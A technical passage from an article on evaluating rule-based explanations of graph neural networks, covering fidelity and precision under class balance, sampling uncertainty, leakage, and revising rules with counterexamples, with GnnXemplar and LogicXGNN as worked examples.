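| Questions (website users) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Minesweeper (grid with mines) | 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| BA-Shapes (planted houses) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The rules for WikiCS and ogbn-arxiv are narrow. When an article satisfies the rule for a WikiCS class, the network nearly always puts it in that class, but the rules miss 42% of the articles that the network puts in a class. On ogbn-arxiv they miss a third. Each of these rules seems to describe only a core of typical members of its class. The Minesweeper rules are too broad, with high recall but more false positives.

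The rules are probably narrow partly because GnnXemplar instructs the language model to write rules that "should not be generic and should be specific to the exemplar node". Each function should return false for nodes that its exemplar doesn't represent, and these can include members of the same class. A shortage of exemplars is a less likely cause, because GnnXemplar keeps adding them until they represent at least 95% of the training nodes.

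The researchers compared GnnXemplar with three older methods: GLGExplainer, GNNInterpreter and GCNeuron, which looks for subgraph patterns that activate individual neurons. GNNInterpreter and GCNeuron produce subgraphs, so the researchers made rules from them by joining each class's subgraphs with "or". Of the 24 combinations of an older method and a dataset, 14 gave no usable rule: the 11 failures of GLGExplainer and GNNInterpreter mentioned earlier, and three in which GCNeuron ran out of memory. The remaining ten scored as follows:

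| Method | Dataset | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNInterpreter | Citeseer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GNNInterpreter | Minesweeper | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GNNInterpreter | BA-Shapes | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| GCNeuron | TAGCora | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| GCNeuron | Citeseer | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GCNeuron | Amazon-ratings | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
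| GCNeuron | Minesweeper | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| GCNeuron | BA-Shapes | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GLGExplainer | Minesweeper | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| GLGExplainer | BA-Shapes | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

GnnXemplar is clearly ahead, but it is harder to tell how good its rules are in absolute terms, because that depends on the make-up of the test sets.

### How class balance changes the scores

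GNNInterpreter's scores on Citeseer are suspiciously round, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00. A rule that is true for every node would get these scores if half of the nodes belonged to the class. But Citeseer has six classes. With the classes in their natural proportions, always-true rules would have an average precision of one sixth, or 0.17, because the six classes' shares of the nodes add up to 1.

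Judging by the numbers, each class's rule therefore appears to have been tested on as many nodes inside the class as outside it. But Armgaan and colleagues mention standard splits "preserving class balance", which if anything suggests that the test sets kept the natural proportions.

Other figures support the inference, however. GCNeuron's scores on Citeseer are what we would expect on balanced sets if its rules were always true for two classes and never true for the other four. Recall would average 2/6, or 0.33. Precision would average (0.5 + 0.5)/6, or 0.17, if a rule that is never true counts as having zero precision. F1 would be 0.22 and fidelity 0.50. (GCNeuron has the same four scores on BA-Shapes. There the pattern would need one always-true rule among three classes, and the dataset has four, so the explanation doesn't fit as neatly.)

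GnnXemplar's own scores allow a further check. Write $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall on a balanced set, and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the share of nodes outside the class for which the rule is true. With equal numbers inside and outside, $P = R/(R+f)$, so

$$f = \frac{R(1-P)}{P}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{R + (1-f)}{2}.$$

For WikiCS, $f$ is 0.58 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.012, and the predicted fidelity is 0.78, which matches the reported value. The formula comes within 0.015 of the reported fidelity on every dataset except Questions, one of the eight, where it gives 0.89 and the reported value is 0.92. The match can't be exact because the published scores are rounded averages. But if the average WikiCS class had made up 10% of the test nodes, the same precision and recall would imply a fidelity of about 0.96 instead of 0.78.

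If the test sets were balanced, precision would be lower on the graph as a whole. Let $\pi$ be the share of all nodes that the network puts in the class. The rule is correctly true for a fraction $\pi R$ of all nodes and wrongly true for a fraction $(1-\pi)f$. Substituting the expression for $f$ cancels $R$ and leaves

$$P_\pi = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\dfrac{1-P}{P}}.$$

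This assumes that the test nodes were a random sample within the class and a random sample outside it. WikiCS has ten classes, so an average class makes up 10% of the nodes, and precision falls from 0.98 to about 0.845. ogbn-arxiv has 40 classes, so an average class makes up 2.5%, and precision falls from 0.99 to about 0.72. The 0.72 figure is rough because a published 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the converted precision between 0.63 and 0.84. Recall stays the same, since it only involves nodes in the class.

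Rule B's precision drops further. The rule is true for 4% of the accounts that the network does not label suspicious. In a graph of 10,000 accounts, 100 of them labeled suspicious, it has 396 false positives and 94 true positives, so its precision is 0.19.

Balancing a test set is acceptable because it gives a rare class enough examples to measure. Azzolin and colleagues report that they removed nurses from the hospital dataset until it had 880 graphs for each profession. A reader who knows the class proportions can convert the precision to any other mix of classes.

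### Trivial baselines and averages

Whether a fidelity score is good also depends on the mix of examples. In the Questions dataset, 97% of users are active (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023, *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*). The network that GnnXemplar explains is right about 97% of users, so it can label at most about 6% as inactive (the 3% who are, plus another 3% by mistake). On the natural mix, a rule that called everyone active would therefore agree with the network at least 94% of the time, beating GnnXemplar's 92%. On a balanced set, the same rule would agree only 50% of the time, so 92% would be a strong result.

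A rule may describe the Minesweeper network perfectly well, but there may not be much to describe. The network's accuracy is 80.4%, and a model that never predicts a mine would be right 80% of the time, because a fifth of the cells hold mines. Platonov and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when classes are very unequal, so for Minesweeper and Questions they report ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member.

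The always-true and never-true rules are the minimum baselines. Comparing against a rule that uses only the node's own features would show whether the graph contributes anything. Platonov and colleagues make a similar comparison using a network that ignores edges. This network has a ROC AUC of 70% on the Questions dataset, compared with 76% for a GCN.

GnnXemplar's rules work from summaries that include the neighbours' predicted classes, so it also needs a baseline that uses only those classes. One of its functions for the "Rule Learning" class in TAGCora gives 0.5 points for certain keywords, 0.3 if more than 80% of the immediate neighbours are in the class, and 0.2 if the same holds two steps away. It returns true if the total reaches 0.5, so a paper with none of the keywords can qualify through its neighbours. The rule's overall score does not measure how much the keywords add beyond the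 neighbours' classes.

A single score per dataset can also hide a bad rule. GnnXemplar's recall of 0.81 on Questions is presumably an average over the two classes, so it could mean 0.81 for each, or 0.99 for active users and 0.63 for inactive ones. In the second case, recall pooled over all users would be 0.98, because hardly any of them are inactive. Reporting scores for each class avoids this ambiguity.

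Fidelity for a whole set of rules is yet another quantity. Cavalcante and Rocha use one decision tree that assigns each node to exactly one class, and count how often that class matches the network's prediction. Their trivial baseline is the share of the largest class, not 50%. Data-grounded fidelity also scores the rules for all classes together, but gives each class equal weight. Cavalcante and Rocha's 90.7% on Cora and GnnXemplar's 83% on TAGCora therefore don't show which method is better.

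### Sampling uncertainty

A score on 200 nodes is an estimate. For a proportion $\hat{p}$ among $n$ independent cases, a common 95% confidence interval is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Here $n$ is the score's denominator, which may be much smaller than the test set. For Rule B, $n$ is 98 for precision, 100 for recall and 200 for fidelity, which gives intervals of 0.90 to 0.98, 0.88 to 0.97, and 0.91 to 0.97 respectively. If a class has only 20 members in the held-out set, its recall is computed from those 20 cases, however many other nodes the set contains.

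A perfect score is uncertain too. If the rule's true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This drops to 5% when

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A rule with perfect agreement on 200 nodes could therefore still have an error rate of about 1.5%. The sets used during revision are often much smaller. GnnXemplar accepts a function once it reaches 95% accuracy on 40 validation nodes, 20 that the exemplar represents and 20 that it doesn't. Even a function that gets all of the first 20 right could miss about 14% of the nodes it is meant to cover.

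The "±" figures in papers often measure something other than how much a score would change with different test graphs. Azzolin and colleagues report the standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds, which shows how much the method's own randomness affects the score. If every run uses the same test graphs, it doesn't show the effect of using other graphs. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for its test-set metrics. For either kind of figure, readers need to know whether the variation comes from new examples or repeated runs.

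To estimate how often a finished rule agrees with the network on the unseen nodes of one graph, a random sample of those nodes is enough. The nodes are connected, but drawing them at random makes the sampled cases independent for this purpose. The connections do matter for claims about other graphs, or about accounts that join later. A rule tends to be right or wrong together on nodes with shared neighbours, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 unrelated cases.

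The effective sample size is approximately $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$, where $m$ is the number of nodes in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. If the 200 nodes form 20 clusters of ten and $\rho$ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 54. The bound after a perfect score then rises from 1.5% to about 5.6%.

### Leakage into the held-out set

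Leakage occurs when information about the held-out answers reaches the rule or whoever writes it. Platonov and colleagues found a severe case in squirrel and chameleon, two popular benchmarks that are networks of Wikipedia articles. The classes depend on monthly traffic, and many nodes have exactly the same traffic and neighbours. One group of these duplicates in chameleon has 92 nodes. Duplicates make up 57% of squirrel and 61% of chameleon, and they appear in both the training and test sets.

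GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, correctly classified 75% of the duplicates in the chameleon dataset but only 46% of the other nodes. When Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, the accuracy of FSGNN, the best model on that dataset, fell from 78% to 41%. These results are for networks that predict true labels, but rules have the same problem. Duplicates share most of their inputs, so the network tends to give them the same answer, and a rule that fits one of them will probably fit the rest.

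Ordinary neighbours can also leak information. GnnXemplar's summaries of training nodes include the predicted classes of neighbours. If some of these neighbours are held-out nodes, their predictions have already influenced the rule.

The strict remedy is to test the rule only on nodes far from those used to write it. After $L$ rounds of message passing, two nodes share no inputs if they are more than $2L$ steps apart. GnnXemplar's network for Minesweeper has three rounds, so the gap must be at least seven steps. On the 100 × 100 grid, where each cell connects to the eight around it, one could write the rule from the top 50 rows, discard the next six and test on the remaining 44. The network for Questions also has three rounds, but no two of the graph's 49,000 users are more than 16 steps apart, and most pairs are probably much closer. A seven-step gap might leave hardly anyone to test on,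 so a second graph from the same source, such as the following year's users, would be more practical.

Distance doesn't help if the rule's inputs contain the answer, as they do in Cavalcante and Rocha's method. Their predicates test whether a word belongs to the minimal explanation of the network's prediction for the node under test, not whether it occurs in a nearby paper. To find that explanation, the method looks up the predicted class, starts with all the words present, and drops each one it can remove without risking a change in the prediction. Only words that favour the predicted class over at least one other class can remain.

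If a paper mentions "backpropagation" but the network classifies it as theory, the word would probably be missing from the explanation. A rule that checks the explanation for the word would then avoid a mistake that a plain keyword rule would make. LogicXGNN's predicates do not use the prediction for the node under test, which may explain part of its lower fidelity on Cora. Cavalcante and Rocha point out that their own predicates differ in this respect from a list of the features at each distance. Scoring a tree trained on such a list would show how much of the fidelity depends on the explanations. It would also provide a rule that people could use without first running the network.

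## Using a rule's errors to improve it

Nodes or graphs on which a rule and the network disagree lower the rule's score, but they also help show what is wrong with the rule. They are easy to collect because labelling a new example takes only one run of the network. Working out which part of the rule caused each error is harder, and in one published example a language model got this wrong.

### GnnXemplar's revision loop

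Each of GnnXemplar's functions should return true only for its exemplar's followers, the training nodes that count the exemplar among their nearest neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues draw 50 followers and 50 other nodes at random and split each group 60:40. This gives 60 nodes for finding errors and 40 for validation. The loop then runs as follows:

1. **Query.** A language model receives summaries of the exemplar, some followers and some other nodes, and writes a first function.
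2. **Run.** A program runs the function on the sampled nodes and lists the false negatives (followers that the function misses) and the false positives.
3. **Feedback.** The language model receives the function and the summaries of the misclassified nodes. It has to name the single most important change, without writing any code yet.
4. **Rewrite.** The model receives the earlier functions, their accuracy and the feedback, and writes a new function.
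5. **Repeat.** The loop returns to step 2 until a function reaches 95% accuracy on the validation nodes or five rounds have passed.

Some exemplars have fewer than the 50 followers needed to fill the sample. Each training node follows its five nearest neighbours, so the average node has five followers.

A function passes if it is right on at least 38 of the 40 validation nodes. The 95% Wilson interval for 38 out of 40 runs from 83.5% to 98.6%, so a function that passes could still be wrong on about one node in six. A function can also pass with both errors in the same group, such as the 20 followers, although the rewriting prompt requires at least 95% accuracy on each group, which would allow only one error among those 20.

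Trying several functions makes the score more optimistic. Suppose every function the model writes is right on 90% of nodes. Each then has a 22% chance of getting at least 38 of 40 right by luck. If the five rounds were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 72%. Because the rounds share the same 40 nodes, their results tend to be correlated, and the true chance is between 22% and 72%. Scoring the chosen function on fresh validation nodes would remove this bias, as long as the exemplar has enough followers left.

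### A revision that could not work

Armgaan and colleagues print the prompts from one round on Questions, the graph of active and inactive users. The exemplar is user 11757. The first function returns true if a user's third feature is above 3.0 and at least half of the user's immediate neighbours are in class 1, the inactive class. The feedback prompt lists two false negatives, users 15365 and 1920, and no false positives.

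The language model's advice was to raise the neighbour threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. It argued that the current threshold was too lenient and let in users who didn't belong. But the function had let in nobody who didn't belong. Its two conditions both have to hold, so raising either threshold can only make it true for fewer users, and it was already missing some. The table shows every user in the printed prompts, with the results of three rules:

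| User | Follower? | Third feature | Neighbours in class 1 | First rule | Threshold raised to 0.7 | Neighbour test only, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11757 | exemplar | 3.95 | 100% | true | true | true |
| 2593 | yes | 3.93 | 100% | true | true | true |
| 9375 | yes | 0.05 | 100% | false | false | true |
| 15365 | yes | 0.59 | 100% | false | false | true |
| 1920 | yes | 0.61 | 43% | false | false | false |
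| 32414 | no | −0.06 | 0% | false | false | false |
| 14315 | no | 0.49 | 0% | false | false | false |

User 15365 passes the neighbour test at either threshold and fails only the feature test. User 1920 fails both tests and misses the higher neighbour threshold by more than the lower one. Dropping the feature test would recover two of the three missed followers, and also lowering the neighbour threshold to 0.4 would recover the third. Seven users are too few to show how many false positives these changes would cause elsewhere, so the new function would still need to go through step 2.

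User 9375 was one of the two followers in the original query. If the prompts come from the same run, the model's first function failed on an example the model had just been given. The neighbour test alone would have classified all the users in that query correctly.

The list of errors in the feedback prompt is also incomplete. It contains only two errors and leaves out user 9375, but the rewriting prompt gives the function's accuracy on followers as 46.03%, or 29 out of 63, which means it misclassified 34. The total of 63 followers also doesn't fit a sample of 50. Armgaan and colleagues may have shortened the prompts for printing. Even so, the two listed errors were enough to show that the feature test was at fault.

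The published summary for the inactive class no longer reflects this advice. Its neighbour threshold is 50%, and it replaces the feature test with a requirement that a user's features closely match the exemplar's.

He and Chen (2025) warn in *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of rule learning with language models, that applying a rule unreliably can hide real contradictions and lead people to keep bad hypotheses. GnnXemplar avoids this in step 2 because a computer runs the code. In step 3, however, the language model has to predict the effect of a change without running it. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is several generations old, and a newer one might well have avoided this mistake, but a program can do this part of the diagnosis more reliably than a language model.

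### Tracing an error to a condition

For a rule made of conditions joined by "and", it is enough to run each condition separately:

```python
conditions = {
    "feature":    lambda v: v["features"][2] > 3.0,
    "neighbours": lambda v: v["share_class_1"] >= 0.5,
}

def failed(v):
    return [name for name, test in conditions.items() if not test(v)]
```

This returns "feature" for user 15365 and both names for user 1920. Fixing a false negative requires loosening or removing every condition on its list. A false positive meets every condition, so its list is empty, and fixing it requires tightening a condition or adding one. When a rule joins several functions with "or", as GnnXemplar's rule for a whole class does, a false positive comes from whichever function returned true, and a false negative occurs only when all of them return false.

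Inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from positive and negative examples, uses the same reasoning to narrow its search. In *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), a hypothesis that accepts a negative example is too general, so the learner discards it and every more general version. A hypothesis that misses a positive example is too specific, so the learner discards every more specific version. This pruning would have excluded the rule with the 0.7 threshold without running it.

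Morel and Cropper (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures*, go further by identifying which part of a hypothesis fails. In one example, a program should remove the last element of a list. The hypothesis requires the list to be empty and then takes its tail, so it misses the example that turns [1, 2] into [1]. The condition "the list is empty" alone causes the miss, so the learner can discard every rule that adds more conditions to it. On the Questions data, "third feature above 3.0" is enough to miss user 15365, so any rule that adds other conditions to it with "and" will miss that user too. Morel and Cropper found that explaining failures can drastically reduce learning times.

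Discarding rules after a single error makes sense only if the final rule has to be perfect. GnnXemplar accepts 5% errors, and a narrower rule that misses one more follower may still be better if it removes ten false positives. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) therefore compares hypotheses by their numbers of true positives and true negatives. These counts also put a limit on what narrowing can achieve. A narrower rule can't gain true positives, and the most it can do is turn every false positive into a true negative, so on $n$ examples

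$$\text{accuracy after narrowing} \le \frac{TP + TN + FP}{n}.$$

The first Questions function had no false positives, so narrowing it could not improve its accuracy. Similarly, loosening a rule can fix only its false negatives.

It helps to record how many errors each revision fixed and how many it introduced, counting false positives and false negatives separately. A change meant to recover missed nodes should reduce false negatives. If it reduces only false positives, the diagnosis was wrong, even if overall accuracy rose.

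### Does repeated revision help?

Armgaan and colleagues compared the full loop with a version in which the language model writes each function in a single attempt. The single-attempt rules had noticeably lower fidelity on every dataset and varied more between runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the loop's finding misclassified nodes and adjusting the rules in response.

That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The loop gets up to five attempts, each with a validation score, while the one-shot version gets only one. Part of the gain could come from having more chances to write a good function. A fairer control would have the model write five functions independently, without feedback, and keep the one with the best validation score. Given the advice in the printed example, this control seems worth running.

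The number of examples used to generate feedback also affects fidelity. Armgaan and colleagues varied the number of followers and other nodes, and fidelity was highest with 20 of each, at 0.78 on WikiCS and 0.92 on Questions. It was lower with one or five, which they attribute to missing patterns of error, and with 100 or 200, which they attribute to the language model's difficulty in picking out the most useful corrections. The drop at 100 or 200 may depend on the language model, and it may be avoidable, since a program could group the errors by failed condition and show a few from each group.

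They recommend 20 of each, although their listed setting is 50. If the 60:40 split applies to 20 of each, only 16 nodes remain for validation, and a function has to get all 16 right to reach 95%. Even then, its true error rate could be as high as 17%.

### Revising for one target and testing on another

The loop trains each function to recognise one exemplar's followers, but the final test scores matches by whether the network puts the node in the class. If a function matches a node in the same class that follows a different exemplar, the match counts as a false positive in the loop but a true positive in the test. If the model then changes the function to exclude that node, recall falls unless another function matches it.

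How often this happens depends on the size of the class. An average WikiCS class has a tenth of the nodes, so about two of the 20 non-followers in the validation set belong to the exemplar's own class. A function that recognised the whole class perfectly would get only those two wrong and score 38 out of 40, which is just enough to pass. On Questions, the network labels at least 94% of users active, so for an active exemplar, nearly all the non-followers are active too. A perfect function for the active class would score little more than 50%, and the loop would reject it even though the final test would rate it as perfect.

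The more likely reason for low recall is that class members that follow other exemplars can't appear as false negatives, so no reported error would lead the language model to extend the function beyond its own exemplar's followers. If same-class nodes among the non-followers were the main reason, recall should be worst for large classes. It is instead lowest on WikiCS (0.58) and ogbn-arxiv (0.67), which have the most classes and so the fewest such nodes.

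In principle, the other exemplars should make up for this. Together they represent at least 95% of the training nodes, so if each function recognised 95% of its followers, the combined rules would find at least about 90% of the nodes in each class on average (0.95 × 0.95). On WikiCS, the rules find far fewer. Either many functions never reached 95% in five rounds, or they fit their followers but don't generalise to new nodes. The final validation accuracy of each function would help show which.

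Two changes would bring the loop closer to the test. First, the non-followers could come only from other predicted classes, so that the loop doesn't penalise a function for correctly accepting members of its own class. Second, after the individual loops, a further round could run the combined rule on fresh training nodes and collect the class members that every function missed, to use as new positive examples or as candidates for new exemplars.

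### Searching for new counterexamples

GnnXemplar can only use errors on nodes already in the graph. Counterexample-guided refinement instead searches for new inputs on which the rule's prediction differs from the model's, adds them to the examples, revises the rule and searches again.

Let $s(G)$ be the network's score for a class, positive when it predicts that class, and let $r(G)$ be 1 if the rule is true and −1 if it is false. Then

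$$\text{margin}(G) = -r(G)\, s(G)$$

is positive exactly when the rule and the network disagree. For the reported-accounts network, the search could go like this, starting from Rule B and counting reports on the account and its neighbours together:

| Round | Rule | Counterexample | Score | Margin | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least three neighbours | unreported account with three unreported neighbours | −2.5 | 2.5 | also require three reports |
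| 2 | at least three neighbours and three reports | reported account with two neighbours, both reported | 0.5 | 0.5 | drop the neighbour count |
| 3 | at least three reports | none | | | |

The last rule is Rule A, which always agrees with the network. Two counterexamples were enough to correct a rule that had 95% fidelity on the held-out accounts.

For a real GNN, finding a graph with a positive margin is a search problem. *AutoGraphForge* (2026), a system for finding graphs that refute mathematical conjectures, defines a margin for each conjecture and offers several ways to maximise it. One translates the problem into a formula for a logic solver. The others edit graphs using tree search, reinforcement learning or simulated annealing, which accepts bad edits at first and becomes stricter later. The search can start from an existing graph, which would suit rule testing because a graph a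 few edits away from a real one is more likely to be realistic. The counterexamples belong with the examples used to revise the rule. In the held-out set, they would make the rule look worse than it is on ordinary graphs.

Refinement from counterexamples was in use before it was applied to neural networks. Model checkers, which are programs that test whether a system meets its specification, often use counterexamples to refine a simplified model of the system. L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, uses them to learn a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a sequence and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. L\* queries a teacher about whether a given sequence belongs to the language, which is the set of sequences the automaton should accept, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher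 has to supply a counterexample. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L\* to describe a recurrent neural network by a finite automaton. Such a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state vector after each symbol.

Running the network answers the first kind of question, but no one can compare an automaton with a network on every possible sequence. Weiss and colleagues therefore grouped the network's states into regions to build a second, rough automaton, which they compared with the one L\* had proposed. When the two automata disagreed on a sequence, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the sequence was a counterexample. If the rough one was wrong, they split one of its regions and continued.

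They compared this directed search with random sampling on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. With a limit of 400 seconds, the directed search produced automata that agreed with each network on 99.98% of its training sequences. The automata from random sampling agreed on 87% for one network and 94% for the other. The automata from the directed search handled parentheses nested eight deep, while those from random sampling handled only two or three levels. The directed search also found an unbalanced sequence that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly.

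The search found similar mistakes in a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples but accepted "25.net" as an address. Random sampling found no counterexamples beyond the one the researchers had supplied. Held-out examples from the usual source can therefore miss errors that a directed search finds in seconds. Weiss and colleagues also found it better to return the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton larger without making it generalise. For graphs, this suggests looking for the smallest graph, or the fewest edits, that produce a disagreement.

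None of the GNN explanation methods described so far searches for new graphs in this way. The closest use on GNNs appears to be in verification, which aims to prove that a network has some property. Verifiers often try to prove the property on a simplified network that covers everything the original can do. If the proof fails, the counterexample may be spurious, meaning it holds for the simplified network but not for the original. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses a spurious counterexample to guide the next, finer simplification.

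*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) applies a similar idea to GNNs. Its verifier treats a set of nodes as equivalent and tries to prove the property. If the proof fails, it tries again with fewer nodes in the set. This refines a simplified network rather than an explanation, but the two tasks are similar. Testing a rule is easier in one respect, because running the rule and the original network on the same graph shows whether they disagree, so no counterexample is spurious.

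### When to stop

A failed search doesn't prove that a rule is correct. Weiss and colleagues point out that even when their two automata agree completely, the network may still differ from both. Random sampling gives a weaker but more precise guarantee. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, which extracts grammars from transformers and other models, accept a proposed grammar if it agrees with the model on every example in a fresh random sample. At the $i$-th check, the sample size is

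$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement, and $\delta$ limits the chance of ever accepting a grammar that exceeds it. If the true rate is above $\epsilon$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ examples is less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$, which equals $\delta/2^i$ at this sample size. Over all checks, these chances add up to at most $\delta$. The growing samples therefore compensate for repeated attempts, unlike GnnXemplar's fixed sample of 40 nodes.

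With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the first check needs 74 examples and the fifth needs 130. The drawback is that a single disagreement means another revision, so a rule that is wrong on 3% of examples would usually fail a check with 74 examples.

The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the examples come. Very few random strings have balanced parentheses, so an automaton that rejects every string would agree with the network on almost all of them. It therefore makes sense to run a directed search until it stops finding realistic counterexamples, then check the rule on a fresh random sample of the graphs that matter to the user. If new counterexamples keep appearing but each affects only a handful of unusual graphs, it may be better to stop and list them as exceptions than to add a condition for each.

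### Errors that no revision can fix

Sometimes the vocabulary cannot express what the network does, for example when the network counts reports but the rule can use only proportions. Account P, which has a report and two reported neighbours out of four, scores 0.5. Another reported account, with one reported neighbour out of two, scores 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. A rule that uses only the account's own report and the share of reported neighbours gives both accounts the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them.

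Such collisions set an upper limit on fidelity. Group the examples so that all members of a group give the same answer to every predicate. A rule has to treat a whole group alike, so the best it can do is side with the majority:

$$\text{highest possible fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g \max(n_g^+, n_g^-),$$

where $n_g^+$ and $n_g^-$ are the numbers of examples in group $g$ that the network puts inside and outside the class. If 100 accounts share a description and the network labels 60 of them suspicious, every rule makes at least 40 errors on that group. When a rule is already close to the limit, further revision is pointless, and the vocabulary needs a new predicate, here the number of reported neighbours.

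The limit is less useful when the features are continuous, because almost every node then forms its own group and the formula gives 100%. An alternative is to train a large, flexible model on the same predicates to predict the network's output. If this model also does badly on held-out nodes despite plenty of training data, the predicates probably lack information that the network uses. If it does well, the predicates contain the information and the problem is in the rule.

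In da Silva and Yovine's work, a single example can show that the vocabulary is inadequate. Their grammars describe nested structures and can accept only sequences in which every opening symbol has a matching closing one, so none of them can fully describe a model that accepts an ill-matched sequence. If the learner finds no such sequence, that is weaker evidence that the vocabulary is adequate, because the learner doesn't try sequences at random. An earlier method assumed, without checking, that the model would reject every ill-matched sequence. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, this assumption produced an automaton with at most three states, while a learner that did check needed up to 53.

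A rule that keeps growing without getting better is another warning sign. For the email network, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training examples was nearly random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could have represented what the network had learned. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) addresses this kind of mismatch. It extracts Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B, then C". Because the model's behaviour may not fit that form, the goal is the tightest set of Horn rules that still allows everything the model allows.

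He and Chen's survey describes two ways to respond to a counterexample. Someone who believes that all swans are white and then sees a black one can lower their confidence in the old hypothesis, by saying "almost all swans are white", or form a new one, such as that colour depends on habitat. For a GNN rule, the first option is to publish it with a lower stated precision, and the second is to add a predicate and run the loop again. The second is usually better when the errors have something in common, such as a shared atom type or an unusually large number of neighbours.

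## Why a rule that matches the predictions can misdescribe the computation

Many different rules can match the same predictions, so a rule can agree with the network on 99% of held-out examples without describing how the network works. Geng and colleagues call LogicXGNN's predicates "model-faithful" because they are "constructed by design to align with the GNN's predictions", but that alignment doesn't show that the network works the way the predicates do.

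### Many rules fit the same examples

A rule over $k$ yes-or-no predicates has to give an answer for each of the $2^k$ combinations of their values. The examples may contain only $m$ of those combinations, and on the rest the rule can give either answer. So if any rule fits the examples perfectly, then

$$2^{\,2^k - m}$$

rules do. LogicXGNN's worked example has six predicates and therefore 64 combinations, and its five graphs show only four of them. The other 60 leave about 10¹⁸ rules that match the network on every graph. Some combinations may be impossible in a real graph, but even if half of the unseen ones were, about a billion rules would remain.

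The decision tree in that example gave the shortest rule, which predicts class 1 if p3 holds (some node has exactly two neighbours). The rule "p6, or p4 without p2" also fits all five graphs, and it doesn't refer to such nodes. A short rule is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily the one the network computes. Training may tend to produce networks that are simple in some sense, but they need not be simple to describe in a vocabulary that somebody chose afterwards.

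LogicXGNN relies on more than agreement with the network's predictions, since it takes its thresholds from the network's embeddings. But its last step replaces each threshold with the input features that best predict it, and a feature that only correlates with the one the network uses could predict it equally well.

Testing on more examples eliminates rules that fit by luck, but not rules like Rule B, which fit because of a regular pattern in the data. Rule B had 95% fidelity on 200 held-out accounts, although the network never counts neighbours, because well-connected accounts in that graph also tend to have reported neighbours. Testing it on 20,000 accounts from the same graph would only give a more precise estimate of its fidelity.

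The few disagreements are more informative. Given the network's formula, the six suspicious accounts that Rule B missed must be reported accounts with exactly two neighbours, both reported. The four false positives must have at least three neighbours but no more than two reports among the account and its neighbours. In these ten cases, the number of neighbours and the number of reports lead to different predictions. If the two had always led to the same prediction in the data, no amount of sampling could have shown which one the network uses.

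The difference matters when someone acts on the rule. An unreported trader with 40 partners, four of them reported, has a score of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the network predicts "suspicious". After reading Rule B, the trader might stop dealing with the 36 unreported partners, but the score would stay at 1.5. Dropping two of the reported partners would lower it to −0.5.

A rule can agree with the network on every possible graph and still misdescribe how the network computes its answer. For example, a rule could count an account and all its neighbours, subtract the unreported ones, and check whether at least three remain. It would always give the same answer as Rule A, and therefore as the network, but the network doesn't take those steps. This makes no difference to the trader, because both rules correctly predict the effect of any change to the graph. It would matter to an engineer who wanted to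 find and modify the part of the network that counts all the neighbours, because the network has no such part.

### Rules that use the network's own predictions

GnnXemplar's functions take as input the classes that the network predicts for a node's neighbours. The network can't use these predictions to classify the node, because it produces them at the same time as its prediction for that node.

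GnnXemplar's function for the "Rule Learning" class in the citation dataset TAGCora can't accurately describe how the network classifies a paper. The network has two rounds of message passing, so its prediction for a paper depends only on papers at most two steps away. The function uses the predicted classes of papers two steps away, and each of those predictions depends on papers up to two steps further out. Editing the text of a paper four steps away could therefore change the function's answer but not the network's prediction.

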